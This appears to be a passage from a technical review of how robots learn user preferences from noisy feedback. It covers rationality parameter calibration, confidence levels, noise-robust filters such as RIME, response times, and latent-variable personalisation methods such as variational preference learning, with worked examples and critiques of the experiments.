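At β = 10, one wrong answer from the user makes the robot's belief that the user is hurried almost certain. At β = 1, the same mistake only lowers its belief in the true preference from 0.50 to 0.44, and the next correct answer makes up for the drop.

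More answers don't necessarily correct for an overestimate of β. Suppose a hurried user answers at β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 10 and asks about the same two paths twenty times. Afterwards, there is a 49% chance that the robot is more than 90% sure the user is careful, and only a 34% chance that it is more than 90% sure the user is hurried. At β = 10, a hurried user would almost never say "A", so the robot treats every "A" as very strong evidence that the user is careful, although this user says it 42% of the time. With the correct β, the robot would stay below 90% confidence in either conclusion about nine times out of ten, which is appropriate for answers this noisy.

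Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry. One is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, whether or not the answers justify it. Another is that the probability that the robot assigns to a user's mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially with the assumed β. For a careful user's mistaken "B", that probability is at most exp(−0.21β), which is 0.81 at β = 1, 0.12 at β = 10 and 0.002 at β = 30.

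The remaining proposition, that if the user never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, seems too strong. A user who never errs always picks A, but at β = 10 the weights that make that choice most probable are (1, 0), which give the largest reward gap, rather than the true (0.7, 0.3). So a robot that assumes too low a β can exaggerate what the user wants. If it asked only about these two paths, it would end up ignoring speed. Asking about varied pairs limits the exaggeration, because the user will choose the faster path in some of them.

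The paper recommends guessing low when there is no good estimate of β, which is sensible as long as the guess isn't extremely low. In the cup example, if a user's true β is 10, the robot needs about three extra answers when it assumes 3 and about a dozen when it assumes 1. That is a small burden for one preference, but a household robot may have dozens to learn.

### When people err in a pattern

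Real users' mistakes are often systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three kinds of biased users, none of whom fit the Boltzmann model at any β. Myopic users gave too little weight to later rewards. Users with an extremal bias judged a path mainly by its most intense moment. Optimistic users overestimated how likely good outcomes were.

With demonstrations, fitting β still helped against myopia and extremal bias. When users had moderate amounts of both, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the robot was given the exact biases. Fitting β did not help against optimism.

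This is partly because the best-fitting β for an optimistic user changed a lot from one reward function to another, so a value measured on calibration rewards did little to predict the best value for the next reward. For myopic users, β stayed nearly constant. But when the myopia was extreme, almost every candidate reward explained the user's behaviour equally well, and the robot could not identify the right one by fitting β.

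### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

β also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison, but a very noisy person will often produce a path that says little about what they want. A comparison can restrict them to two paths that the robot picked because the choice between them is revealing. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons told the robot more at low β and demonstrations told it more at high β.

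A robot that assumes the same β for every kind of feedback can therefore ask for the wrong kind. In one simulation, users were very noisy when demonstrating (β = 0.1) and reliable when comparing (β = 10). Most of the benefit of knowing these values came from choosing better queries. In another simulation, the robot overestimated every β, and interpreting the answers correctly mattered more than choosing better queries.

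### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tested fitting β on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. They made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The grid advanced six steps a second, and anyone who didn't press a key in time kept moving in the same direction. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, holding out each reward in turn.

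Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). People made few mistakes on comparisons, so β = 1 was an underestimate and did little harm. Fitting β helped most clearly when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values overstate the evidence if the test treated the trials as independent.

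The robots with a fixed β also had only five answers each, while the fitted robots had twenty more for calibration. The experiment therefore shows that knowing β helps, but not that measuring it is the best use of twenty answers.

In the cup example, calibration may not be worthwhile. Suppose careful and hurried users are equally common and all answer at β = 1. A robot that knows β and asks five questions guesses the right type 62% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 without checking and spends all 25 questions on the preference is right 74% of the time. If it wrongly assumes β = 10, it is still right 70% of the time, but far too confident. The example favours skipping calibration because there are only two types of user and the robot only has to name the likelier one. Calibration looks better if the robot has to know how confident it should be, or can reuse β for many preferences.

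### What "confident" means to different people

A robot can also simply ask people how sure they are. In *uncertainty-unified preference learning*, which Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, introduced, users pick one of two options and say whether they are very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain. The method gives each confidence level l its own noise parameter u:

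P(first option chosen) = Φ((R₁ − R₂)/u_l),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger u means a noisier answer, so it plays the opposite role to β. The robot represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with error bars, instead of a weighted sum of features.

The difficulty is that one person's "confident" is another's "uncertain". Peng and colleagues therefore measure what each user means by these words:

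1. The robot shows the user a pair of options with assigned reward values and asks them to treat those values as their own.
2. The user says how confident they would be in choosing between the two.
3. After many pairs, the robot averages the reward gaps at which the user chose each confidence level and expresses each average as a fraction of the full range of rewards.
4. It sets u so that an answer at that level separates the robot's estimates of the two rewards by the same fraction of the largest separation that one answer can produce.

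Suppose the assigned values run from 0 to 10. One user says "confident" when the values differ by 6 on average, and another says it when they differ by 3. The robot then lets a "confident" answer separate its two estimates by 60% of the maximum for the first user and 30% for the second. Without calibration, it would use 67% for both.

This measurement differs from Ghosal and colleagues' because it records how people describe reward gaps of different sizes, but not how often they pick the worse option. If someone is always confident but often wrong, the calibration would still treat their confident answers as reliable.

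Eight people each answered 50 calibration questions based on an imaginary preference for room temperature. They then used three versions of the system, giving 20 answers per trial. On another assigned reward function, the average rating was 5.5 without confidence levels, 5.0 with uncalibrated levels and 7.2 with calibrated levels. Asking about confidence without calibration did not improve ratings here, although it did make the learned function more accurate.

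The robot experiments are more informative because people expressed their own preferences. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across each participant's table, and participants told it which spots were more important to avoid. With calibration, they rated what it learned at 7.0 and its motion at 7.5. They had no clear preference between the other two versions. In the other experiment, a mobile robot passed a row of plants and a rack while fetching an apple. The ratings were 5.3 without confidence levels, 6.5 with uncalibrated levels and 7.5 with calibrated ones. The calibrated version reached 8.6 when the robot could ask extra questions while it was still unsure.

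A one- or two-point gain is encouraging, particularly because the calibration used imaginary room temperatures and the gain appeared in quite different tasks. But only eight people took part, and the calibrated system again had 50 more answers per person. Nobody tested whether 50 more answers about the coffee or the apple would have helped just as much. The paper's ablation study doesn't settle this either, because it used simulated users and never removed the calibration step, only the confidence model and a related correction to the robot's error bars.

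Peng and colleagues also note that the method offers no advantage for users who call themselves "very confident" every time, and that it loses accuracy if someone uses the words differently from one task to the next.

### Correcting errors instead of discounting them

β tells a robot how much to trust an answer, but not in which direction the answer is likely to be wrong. MIND MELD, which Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, developed, tries to learn the direction as well. It is for training in which the robot drives and a person continually shows how they would steer instead. People are bad at this. Some react late, some turn the wheel too far, and a robot that copies their corrections learns the same faults.

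To measure these faults, Schrum and colleagues had 34 people steer along with twelve recorded simulator drives toward a large orange ball. A path planner computed the right steering at every moment. A neural network learned to predict how each person's steering differed from the planner's, based on a stretch of the person's corrections and a personal embedding (a short list of numbers that describes their steering style). Everyone shares the same network, so it can learn from all of them what late or exaggerated steering looks like, while the embedding records how much of each a particular person shows. Training also rewards embeddings that another part of the network can infer from the person's corrections, which encourages them to reflect how the person actually steers.

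The correction brought people's steering 63% closer to the planner's. In an earlier simulation, it removed 61% of the error on the calibration drives and almost as much, 55%, on new ones. But the new drives were an easy test because each simulated driver kept the same style throughout. Real people may steer late around obstacles and early on an open road.

If a person's errors are consistent, correcting them is much better than measuring β. A driver who is always half a second late would get a low β, and the robot would ignore much of what they did. MIND MELD could shift their steering half a second earlier and use nearly all of it. However, it needs a right answer for every calibration task. There is one for driving to an orange ball, but not for how close a cup should pass to somebody's laptop. If a person takes wide corners because they like them, MIND MELD would correct that preference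 along with their errors.

### A separate β for each answer

Reliability can also vary from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every answer its own β, using a language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen option reflects a cognitive bias:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ sets the value of D at which the system starts to discount an answer, and k sets how sharply β falls around that value. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05. The user doesn't have to answer any calibration questions.

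Horter and colleagues tested this on language models rather than robots, with questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time. Training on these preferences lowered that to about 2% with a fixed β, but raised it to 68% when β varied by answer. Other fixed values of β didn't help, because the biased answers were still in the majority.

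The improvement depended heavily on the language model that judged the answers. In effect, this model supplied much of the information that the annotators' answers lacked. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for types of bias that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but there was practically no improvement for types where it was barely better than guessing.

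That works for questions with a right answer but is risky for preferences. A judge that favors keeping coffee away from laptops might treat the hurried user's "B" as a mistake. The robot would then give less weight to the answers that distinguish this user from a careful one. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and argue that they reinterpret answers only where psychologists have documented irrational choices. A judge that mistakes an unusual taste for one of those biases would still do harm.

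### Can people answer for a reward that isn't theirs?

Calibration with assigned rewards measures how well people follow someone else's instructions. In Ghosal and colleagues' comparisons, participants could see the value of each colour and the time spent on it, so they could calculate which path was better. Their mistakes were slips in calculation or attention. When people judge a robot by their own preferences, they have nothing to calculate, but they may be undecided about what they prefer.

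These differences can raise or lower the estimate. Having to remember an unfamiliar reward causes extra mistakes, which lowers the fitted β and errs on the safe side. But people who are assigned a reward don't have to decide what they want, so they look more reliable than they will be later, which is the more dangerous error.

A β measured on assigned rewards may also be on the wrong scale for a user's own preferences, which don't come in points. Ghosal and colleagues gave every reward function the same overall size, so a β measured on one was on the right scale for the next. Real users may care a great deal about one task and hardly at all about another. Suppose a user has β = 10 on assigned rewards but cares only half as much about where the robot carries a cup. They will answer as if β were 5, and a robot that relies on the calibrated value will be overconfident. The original problem of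 separating β from the strength of a preference therefore returns when users answer according to their own preferences.

A robot could check for this by repeating a few questions about the user's own preferences. A user with β = 10 and a gap of 0.21 should repeat their answer about 81% of the time, while one who cares half as much should do so about 62% of the time. Telling these users apart would take a few dozen repeated questions, on top of the calibration already done.

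Ghosal and colleagues describe the assigned-reward method as a simple way to study whether β matters. They suggest that a practical system could estimate β and the reward together from ordinary answers, but leave open how best to do that.

The evidence on whether a measured β carries over is mixed. In the same grid, it carried over to new assigned rewards for people and for simulated users with some biases, but not for optimistic simulated users. We should not expect it to carry over between kinds of feedback, because the same seven people were reliable at comparisons and poor at demonstrations. Peng and colleagues have the best evidence that calibration can work across tasks, but they measured how people use words, which may be more stable than how often people make mistakes.

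The longer a measurement of a user's noise stays accurate, the fewer calibration questions the user has to answer per task. Fifty questions before the first task average out to five per task if the result holds for ten tasks. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues measured anyone again on a later day, when the person might have been more tired or more used to the robot.

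## Can a robot learn from noisy answers without measuring each user?

Measuring how noisy a user's answers are can take 20 to 50 questions before the robot has learned anything about what that user wants. The robot can skip those questions if its learning rule tolerates wrong answers whatever the user's error rate.

### A floor under every answer

The simplest such rule is Christiano and colleagues' assumption that each answer has a 10% chance of being random. It changes the predicted probability of an answer from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. One answer can therefore change the odds between two candidate reward functions by a factor of at most 0.95/0.05, or 19.

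Suppose the robot in the cup example assumes β = 30 and its careful user says "B" by mistake. The robot's belief in "careful" drops from 0.50 to 0.002 without the floor, but only to 0.05 with it. The floor limits the effect of each correct answer in the same way, so the robot needs at least two of them to go from 50% to 99% confidence.

The floor also changes how a neural network learns. Each answer pulls the network's predicted score gap towards the option that the user picked. Under the plain Boltzmann model, the strength of this pull is 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of that answer. The least expected answers therefore pull hardest, and many of those are slips. With the floor, the pull is 0.9P(1 − P)/(0.9P + 0.05). When P is 11%, the pull is 0.59 instead of 0.89, and when P is 0.2%, it is 0.03 instead of almost 1. The floor thus acts as a mild filter and, like all such filters,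 makes a network with wrong predictions ignore correct answers.

### Trust, discard or flip

*RIME* filters more aggressively. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so that partway through training, a wrong answer usually contradicts the network's prediction. The method works as follows:

1. Before asking any questions, the robot explores on its own and trains the reward network to predict how novel each state is. This "warm start" gives the filter a better starting point than random predictions.
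2. Once the user has answered some questions, the network computes the probability P that it would have given to each answer. The mismatch is −ln P.
3. The robot keeps answers with a mismatch below a lower threshold and discards those above it. If the mismatch exceeds 6.9, meaning that the network gave the answer less than one chance in a thousand, the robot reverses the answer instead.
4. The network trains on the kept and reversed answers, and the robot repeats the check at the next training step.

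The lower threshold moves during training. Let ρ be the largest loss on any answer that the robot trusted at the last update. If correct answers have a loss of at most ρ, the network gives each of them a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a wrong answer gets at most 1 − exp(−ρ). Its mismatch is then at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 2.35, so the robot would discard any answer that the network considers less than 9.5% likely.

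RIME adds some slack, because the robot's motions change as it learns and an unfamiliar motion can make a correct answer look wrong. The slack starts at three standard deviations of the mismatches and shrinks to one. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the robot at first discards answers to which its model assigns a probability below 0.9%, and later those below 4.3%.

The tests used simulated users who gave the opposite answer at a fixed rate (the "mistake" type from B-Pref). The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, which doesn't handle noise. The results are averages over five error rates of up to 30%.

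| Simulated task | Answers used | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500–1,000 | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah running | 500–1,000 | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000–4,000 | 209 | 416 |
| Arm presses a button | 10,000–20,000 | 50% | 86% |
| Arm sweeps an object into place | 10,000–20,000 | 19% | 52% |
| Arm uses a hammer | 20,000–80,000 | 26% | 42% |

(The first three rows are task scores and the others are success rates.)

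Filtering helped on every task except running, but errors still lowered scores substantially. With 500 answers, the two-legged walker scored 909 when 10% of the answers were wrong and 493 when 30% were. With 1,000 answers at the 30% error rate, it scored 741. That score fell to 457 without the warm start, 492 without discarding answers, and 693 without reversing answers. Reversing mattered more on the button task, where success fell from 80% to 51% without it.

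These numbers of answers are for teaching a robot a skill from scratch. At four seconds per answer, 1,000 answers take over an hour and 80,000 take about 89 hours. RIME therefore removes the need to calibrate for noise, but calibrating the robot to each user still takes a long time.

In one test with real people, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot. RIME learned consecutive backflips from only 100 of their answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of those answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward function. If these disagreements were random flips, the 100 answers together would contain about three bits of information, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. But if the students answered 20 clear questions correctly and guessed at random on the other 80, their expected error rate would also be 40%, and they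 would have supplied 20 bits. Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable opinions about what a good backflip looks like. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that RIME can cope with 40% random errors.

### Many annotators with one goal

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) stabilises the reward network instead of sorting the answers. The network converts each state and action into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers (the latent space), then computes a reward from a sample of that distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a standard bell curve. This limits how much information about each input the network can use, so a few contradictory answers can't change the rewards much.

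The penalty has to be surprisingly strong. In the running task, the score was around 200 with a penalty weight of 1, around 400 with a weight of 10, and nearly 600 with a weight of 100. Xue and colleagues also train several networks and give more influence to those whose distributions are furthest from the bell curve. They reason that a network that has learned nothing useful about an input stays close to that curve.

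The experiment used 100 simulated annotators who differed in β, short-sightedness, slip rate (up to 20%) and readiness to call a tie. With these annotators, PEBBLE scored about half as high on two-legged walking as it did with a perfect teacher, and the new method recovered almost all of the loss. Despite the paper's title, all 100 annotators judged by the same true reward, so the experiment varied their errors but not their preferences.

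The method is less suitable for a personal robot because it clearly beat PEBBLE with ten or a hundred annotators, but not with one. According to *RIME*, it also needed roughly 100 times as many answers as RIME did. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) cites an alternative by Heo, Lee and colleagues that mixes corrupted preferences to make learning robust with little feedback.

### Practising on noisy users

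A designer can also train a network on simulated users in advance, so that it has learned what noisy answers look like before it is used with a real person. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, did this for a robot that sets a table. The robot has to finish the task, but it treats the user's preferences as soft constraints, which it satisfies where it can. The three preferences were how to leave the cupboards, how many of them to open, and in what order to do things. The network predicted all three from a user's ten answers.

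Ten answers often fit several sets of preferences, so the researchers trained the network to predict how likely each set was. They computed the target probabilities either from the answers the simulated users would have given without errors (clean targets) or from the answers with errors (noisy targets). The table shows how often the network got all three preferences right.

| Noise in training answers | Targets | Error-free test answers | Test at β = 10 | Test at β = 1 | Test at β = 0.5 |
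|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 72% | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| β = 10 | Clean | 68% | 65% | 22% | 17% |
| β = 10 | Noisy | 61% | 53% | 14% | 11% |
| β = 1 | Clean | 17% | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| β = 1 | Noisy | 26% | 25% | 13% | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | Clean | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| β = 0.5 | Noisy | 27% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

Noisy targets did worse than clean ones when the training answers had few errors and better when they had many, though mostly on test users who made few errors. The best choice overall was to train on slightly noisy answers with clean targets. This did four percentage points worse on error-free users and two to five points better on the others, without any calibration questions.

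The network also did much better on noisy users than a simple rule that rejects any preference that conflicts with even one answer. That rule was right 90% of the time with error-free answers but only 7% of the time at β = 1, because a single wrong answer rules out the user's true preference. Even the best network was right only 22% of the time at β = 1, since no training method can supply information that ten very noisy answers don't contain.

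### Letting people say that they can't decide

Much of the noise comes from forcing people to choose when they have no clear preference. In *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) let users flag a comparison as too difficult. Their system, CLAUS, used the flags to estimate the user's uncertainty and choose later questions. In a user study, it needed fewer questions than methods that forced a choice and was nearly as accurate.

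A "can't decide" answer can be more informative than a choice. Suppose a cup user gives this answer whenever two paths score within 0.1 of each other, and otherwise never makes a mistake. If the user can't decide between paths A and B, the clearance weight must be between 0.46 and 0.62 (with weights that sum to 1). If an error-free user were forced to choose and picked A, we would know only that the weight is above 0.54.

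People can be undecided because they find the options equally good or because they can't compare them. Christiano and colleagues gave people comparing clips a separate button for each case. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the clips' scores closer together, and dropped comparisons that people said they couldn't make.

The same scheme can handle weak preferences. If the robot records "slightly better" as a 75–25 vote, training moves the network toward a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of pushing the two scores ever further apart. But 75 is arbitrary, and people mean different things by "slightly better". That is why the calibrated confidence levels described earlier needed 50 extra questions.

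### How long people take to answer

Response times might provide similar information without extra questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that they take almost no effort to collect. They are usually explained with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) places the barriers at a and −a and sets the drift rate equal to the reward gap v. The probability of picking the better option is then 1/(1 + exp(−2av)), which is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. So a user with a high β waits for more evidence before answering.

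The average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av), which depends on a and v separately. The careful user with β = 10 and the more cautious, less reliable one with β = 5 described earlier both pick path A 89% of the time, so the robot can't tell them apart from their choices alone. But the second user's barrier is half as far away and their evidence drifts twice as fast, so they should decide in a quarter of the time. By recording times, the robot could estimate β from the same answers it uses to learn the preference.

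*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion. A model that has to infer a new person's reward from a few examples, without retraining, can't always do so from choices alone, but it can if the examples also include response times. But the result assumes several independent annotators who share one reward function, while a household robot usually has one user.

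Response times are hard to interpret because people spend time on things other than deciding. The 2024 model allows for this with a fixed delay for taking in the question. That is plausible for two words on a screen but less so for two robot motions, which can take seconds to watch and become distinguishable at different moments. A user who glances at the oven would also appear undecided. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn how strong preferences are, on the same reasoning that strong preferences lead to quick decisions. This holds on average, but an individual slow answer is weak evidence that the user found the options nearly equal.

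### When errors cluster

The tests of RIME assumed that users are equally likely to err on every question. Real people err more on some questions than on others, for example when two motions look alike or an important detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on the trajectories in this way. They used the same three walking and running tasks, with error rates from 10% to 40% and five runs per setting. The main types of error were:

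- **Distance:** the user errs on pairs of similar trajectories. A variant called VAE measures similarity with a neural network's compressed description of each trajectory.
- **Magnitude:** the user errs when the robot's joint torques differ greatly between the two trajectories.
- **Margin:** the user errs on the pairs that the reward network itself scores as nearly equal.
- **Hybrid:** a mixture of margin errors and one of the other types.

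The running task produced the most dramatic failures. These are the scores at a 40% error rate:

| Type of error | RIME | PEBBLE (no noise handling) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 |
| Distance | 270 | 231 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 |
| Distance hybrid | 0 | 280 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 79 | 56 |
| VAE | 212 | 239 |
| VAE hybrid | 251 | 344 |

RIME learned almost nothing from answers with margin or distance-hybrid errors, while PEBBLE still made progress. This is probably because RIME's filter targets answers that strongly contradict the network's predictions, and wrong answers on close calls don't contradict them strongly. If the network gives A a 52% chance of winning, the mismatch is 0.65 for the answer "A" and 0.73 for "B", whichever is right. The filter then keeps the errors, and may discard correct answers that contradict what the network has learned from those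 errors.

According to the paper's abstract, a method without noise handling can beat the noise-robust one "in the majority of settings". That phrase is easy to misread. In 94% of settings on the running task, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking, RIME, the noise-robust method, was not consistently the best of four methods. PEBBLE, which has no noise handling, had a better reported average than RIME in 18 of 28 trajectory-dependent settings on the running task, but in only 8 of 28 on two-legged walking and 4 of 28 on four-legged walking. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. RIME is therefore usually the better choice of the two, but it can fail completely where PEBBLE doesn't.

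The margin test is also harsher than real life because it reverses every answer on the closest pairs. A person who can't tell two motions apart will still be right about half the time. If people guessed on the closest 40% of pairs and answered the rest correctly, their overall error rate would be 20%, and their guesses wouldn't consistently favor the wrong motion.

Which answers are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model (a program that interprets images and text) judge pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on nearly identical pictures. The robot trained on its answers still scored −201, better than the −2,237 it scored when errors at the same rate were spread evenly. Confusing two almost identical pole angles does little harm because they are about equally good.

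Li and colleagues also found a remedy for distance errors. On two-legged walking, they gave RIME the type of error and trained it only on the pairs least likely to be affected. When they also supplied the error rate, this consistently beat ordinary RIME. But a robot would have to learn the type and rate of its user's errors, which brings back the noise calibration these methods were supposed to avoid. *TREND* (2025), in which three reward networks select reliable answers for one another, reportedly withstands 40% uniform errors. It also needs demonstrations, and Li and colleagues could not test it on clustered errors because its code was not public.

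### Sincere answers that look like mistakes

Filters can also treat minority preferences as errors when a company pools answers from many users. Suppose 90% of cup users are careful, 10% are hurried, and nobody makes mistakes. The reward network will learn that users usually choose path A, so each hurried user's "B" will look like a mistake. If the network's predicted probability for A rises above 99.9%, RIME will reverse those answers and count them as votes for the path the hurried users dislike.

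Some researchers classify such answers as errors from the start. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats suspect answers as rare outliers, and lists "personal bias" and "context ambiguity" among the reasons people give incorrect or inconsistent ones. But if the "bias" is a preference for fast robots, or the "ambiguity" is that the cup was empty that day, the answer was correct.

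A robot with a single owner avoids the first case but not the second. If the cup is empty one day in ten and the robot doesn't detect this, the owner's answers on those days are a minority too, and the filter may remove the only evidence that the owner's preference depends on whether the cup is empty.

None of the experiments on these filters tests whether this happens. The simulated users in the RIME, Xue and Li studies all shared one true reward for each task, and the backflip study could not separate the students' tastes from their errors. The closest evidence comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), where most simulated users wanted a household robot to put their bowl on the desk, and an ordinary single reward model learned the majority's choice. That experiment used no filter, so a robot can fail to learn the minority's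 preference even when it keeps all of their answers.

Using several reward networks doesn't necessarily help a robot account for differences between users. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blends several specialised networks so that conflicting answers don't all have to fit one model, and reports better predictions and more reliable policies than with single networks. But the blend depends on the trajectory, so path A gets the same score for a careful user as for a hurried one unless the robot also knows who is asking.

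Researchers could easily test this directly by giving 80% of simulated users one reward function and 20% another, training with and without the filter, and scoring the result separately for each group. Repeating the test with different error rates would show how much the filter lowers the minority's score while raising the average.

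## Can data from earlier users replace most of a new user's answers?

If the company knows which answers came from the same person, it can learn how its users' preferences differ, even from answers that look like mistakes next to everyone else's. A new user's answers then only have to show where that user falls within the known variation. Suppose 80% of earlier cup users were careful, 20% were hurried, and all of them answered at β = 10. The robot can assign an 80% probability to the next user being careful before it asks anything, and 99% after a single "A". Without this history, it would have to consider every possible combination of weights.

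### How variational preference learning works

Nobody has to define the types of user in advance. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues train two neural networks to discover the variation from comparisons alone. Variational preference learning (VPL) needs only one thing that ordinary training doesn't, which is a set of several answers from each person. Training repeats these steps:

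1. An encoder reads one user's labelled comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 8 to 32 numbers. These numbers form the latent variable z, a description of the user's taste that nobody observes directly. The variances show how uncertain the description is.
2. The program draws a value of z from this distribution.
3. A reward network takes a state of the robot together with z and computes a score, r(s, z). The same state can score high with one user's z and low with another's.
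4. The Boltzmann model turns the scores into predicted answers, and the program adjusts both networks to improve the following objective.

For each user, the objective is

E[ln P(answers | z)] − λ·KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is the prior, the distribution of z before a user has answered anything. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's answers. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, on the KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every training user a private code that says nothing about new users.

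VPL also trains a single policy for the robot, which takes z as an input, using many values of z drawn from the prior. Scale is a problem because comparisons give only limited information about the size of reward differences, so the learned scores can be far larger for some values of z than for others. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each state's score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other states, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is the same kind of average as the Borda count, but it covers one user instead of a crowd.

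A new user labels a few comparisons, the encoder computes z from them, and the policy runs with that z. Neither network needs further training.

### Results with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated robots with 2 to 16 labels per user. In a maze, each simulated user wanted the robot to reach one of two places and always preferred whichever state was closer to that place. In the other tasks, a robot arm put a box in one of two places, and a mobile robot put a bowl in one of five places or tidied a kitchen by material or by function. In every task, VPL succeeded more often than a single reward function or distributional preference learning. In the maze, it did about as well as a policy that knew each user's goal. It also outperformed the other two methods with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users who each ranked the five places for the bowl.

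These small numbers of labels can be enough because there is little left to learn. Identifying one of two goals takes one bit of information and one of ten takes 3.3, so four error-free answers can be enough for ten goals. If users err 20% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.28 bits, so identifying one of ten goals takes at least about 12 answers.

The choice of questions matters too. In the kitchen task, accuracy rose with the number of answers partly because some questions were about objects that all users would put in the same place. When VPL picked the questions whose answers were most informative about z, about two questions worked as well as eight random ones.

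The only test with wrong answers used language models. In that test, VPL still predicted preferences better than earlier methods when 25% of a new user's answers were flipped, and having more answers made it more robust. A simple calculation suggests why more answers help. If there are two types of user and every question separates them equally well, the majority of eight answers identifies the type 93% of the time when each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with 75% for two answers.

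### When the latent variable carries no information

With few or noisy answers, z is often poorly determined. An encoder that works properly then outputs a wide distribution, which narrows as the user answers more questions. Posterior collapse is a more serious failure, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every user and the reward network learns a reward that doesn't depend on z. Extra questions then don't help, because VPL has become a single reward function for all users.

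The objective itself can cause this. If half the cup users are careful and half are hurried, recording a user's type in z adds at least one bit of KL penalty at λ = 1. It also improves the network's prediction of each answer about paths A and B, by 0.62 bits at β = 10 but only 0.012 bits at β = 1. Recording the type therefore improves the objective after two answers per user at β = 10, but only after dozens at β = 1. With fewer answers, ignoring the differences between users gives a better objective value.

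A smaller λ lowers the penalty for storing information in z, but it doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested VPL on language models with λ as low as 0.0000003. With four types of simulated user, z carried no information in any of their six settings. They suggest that noisy answers make z unreliable early in training, while the reward network can improve its predictions from only the text it is scoring.

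Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing all of a user's answers to create an imaginary user with the opposite taste. In a working encoder, the mean of z changes sign and the variance stays the same, whereas a collapsed encoder gives both users the same z. Their remedy, *swap-guided preference learning*, adds a term to the objective that rewards the encoder for reversing the mean and keeping the variance. It also lets z have a more complicated distribution than a bell curve and lets the reward network vary how much it relies on z.

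With four types of user, the swap method raised accuracy from 57% to about 62%, and none of the tested settings collapsed. With two types, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Poddar and colleagues earlier reported 61% for VPL with four types and 75% with two, using an older language model and no KL penalty, so VPL doesn't always collapse. Nobody has yet tried the swap method on a robot.

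### A shared set of basis rewards

A designer can learn a small set of basis rewards from earlier users and fit only the weights on those rewards to each new user, instead of encoding the user in a latent variable. The new user's reward is then a weighted sum, as in the cup example, but with features learned from data instead of designed by an engineer.

For robots, the most direct test is in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026). Their method, P3L, uses a neural network to describe every trajectory with a list of numbers. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, then extracts a few directions from these differences. Each direction and its opposite serve as basis rewards.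 For a new user, the weight of a basis reward is proportional to

exp(average log-probability that it gives to the user's answers).

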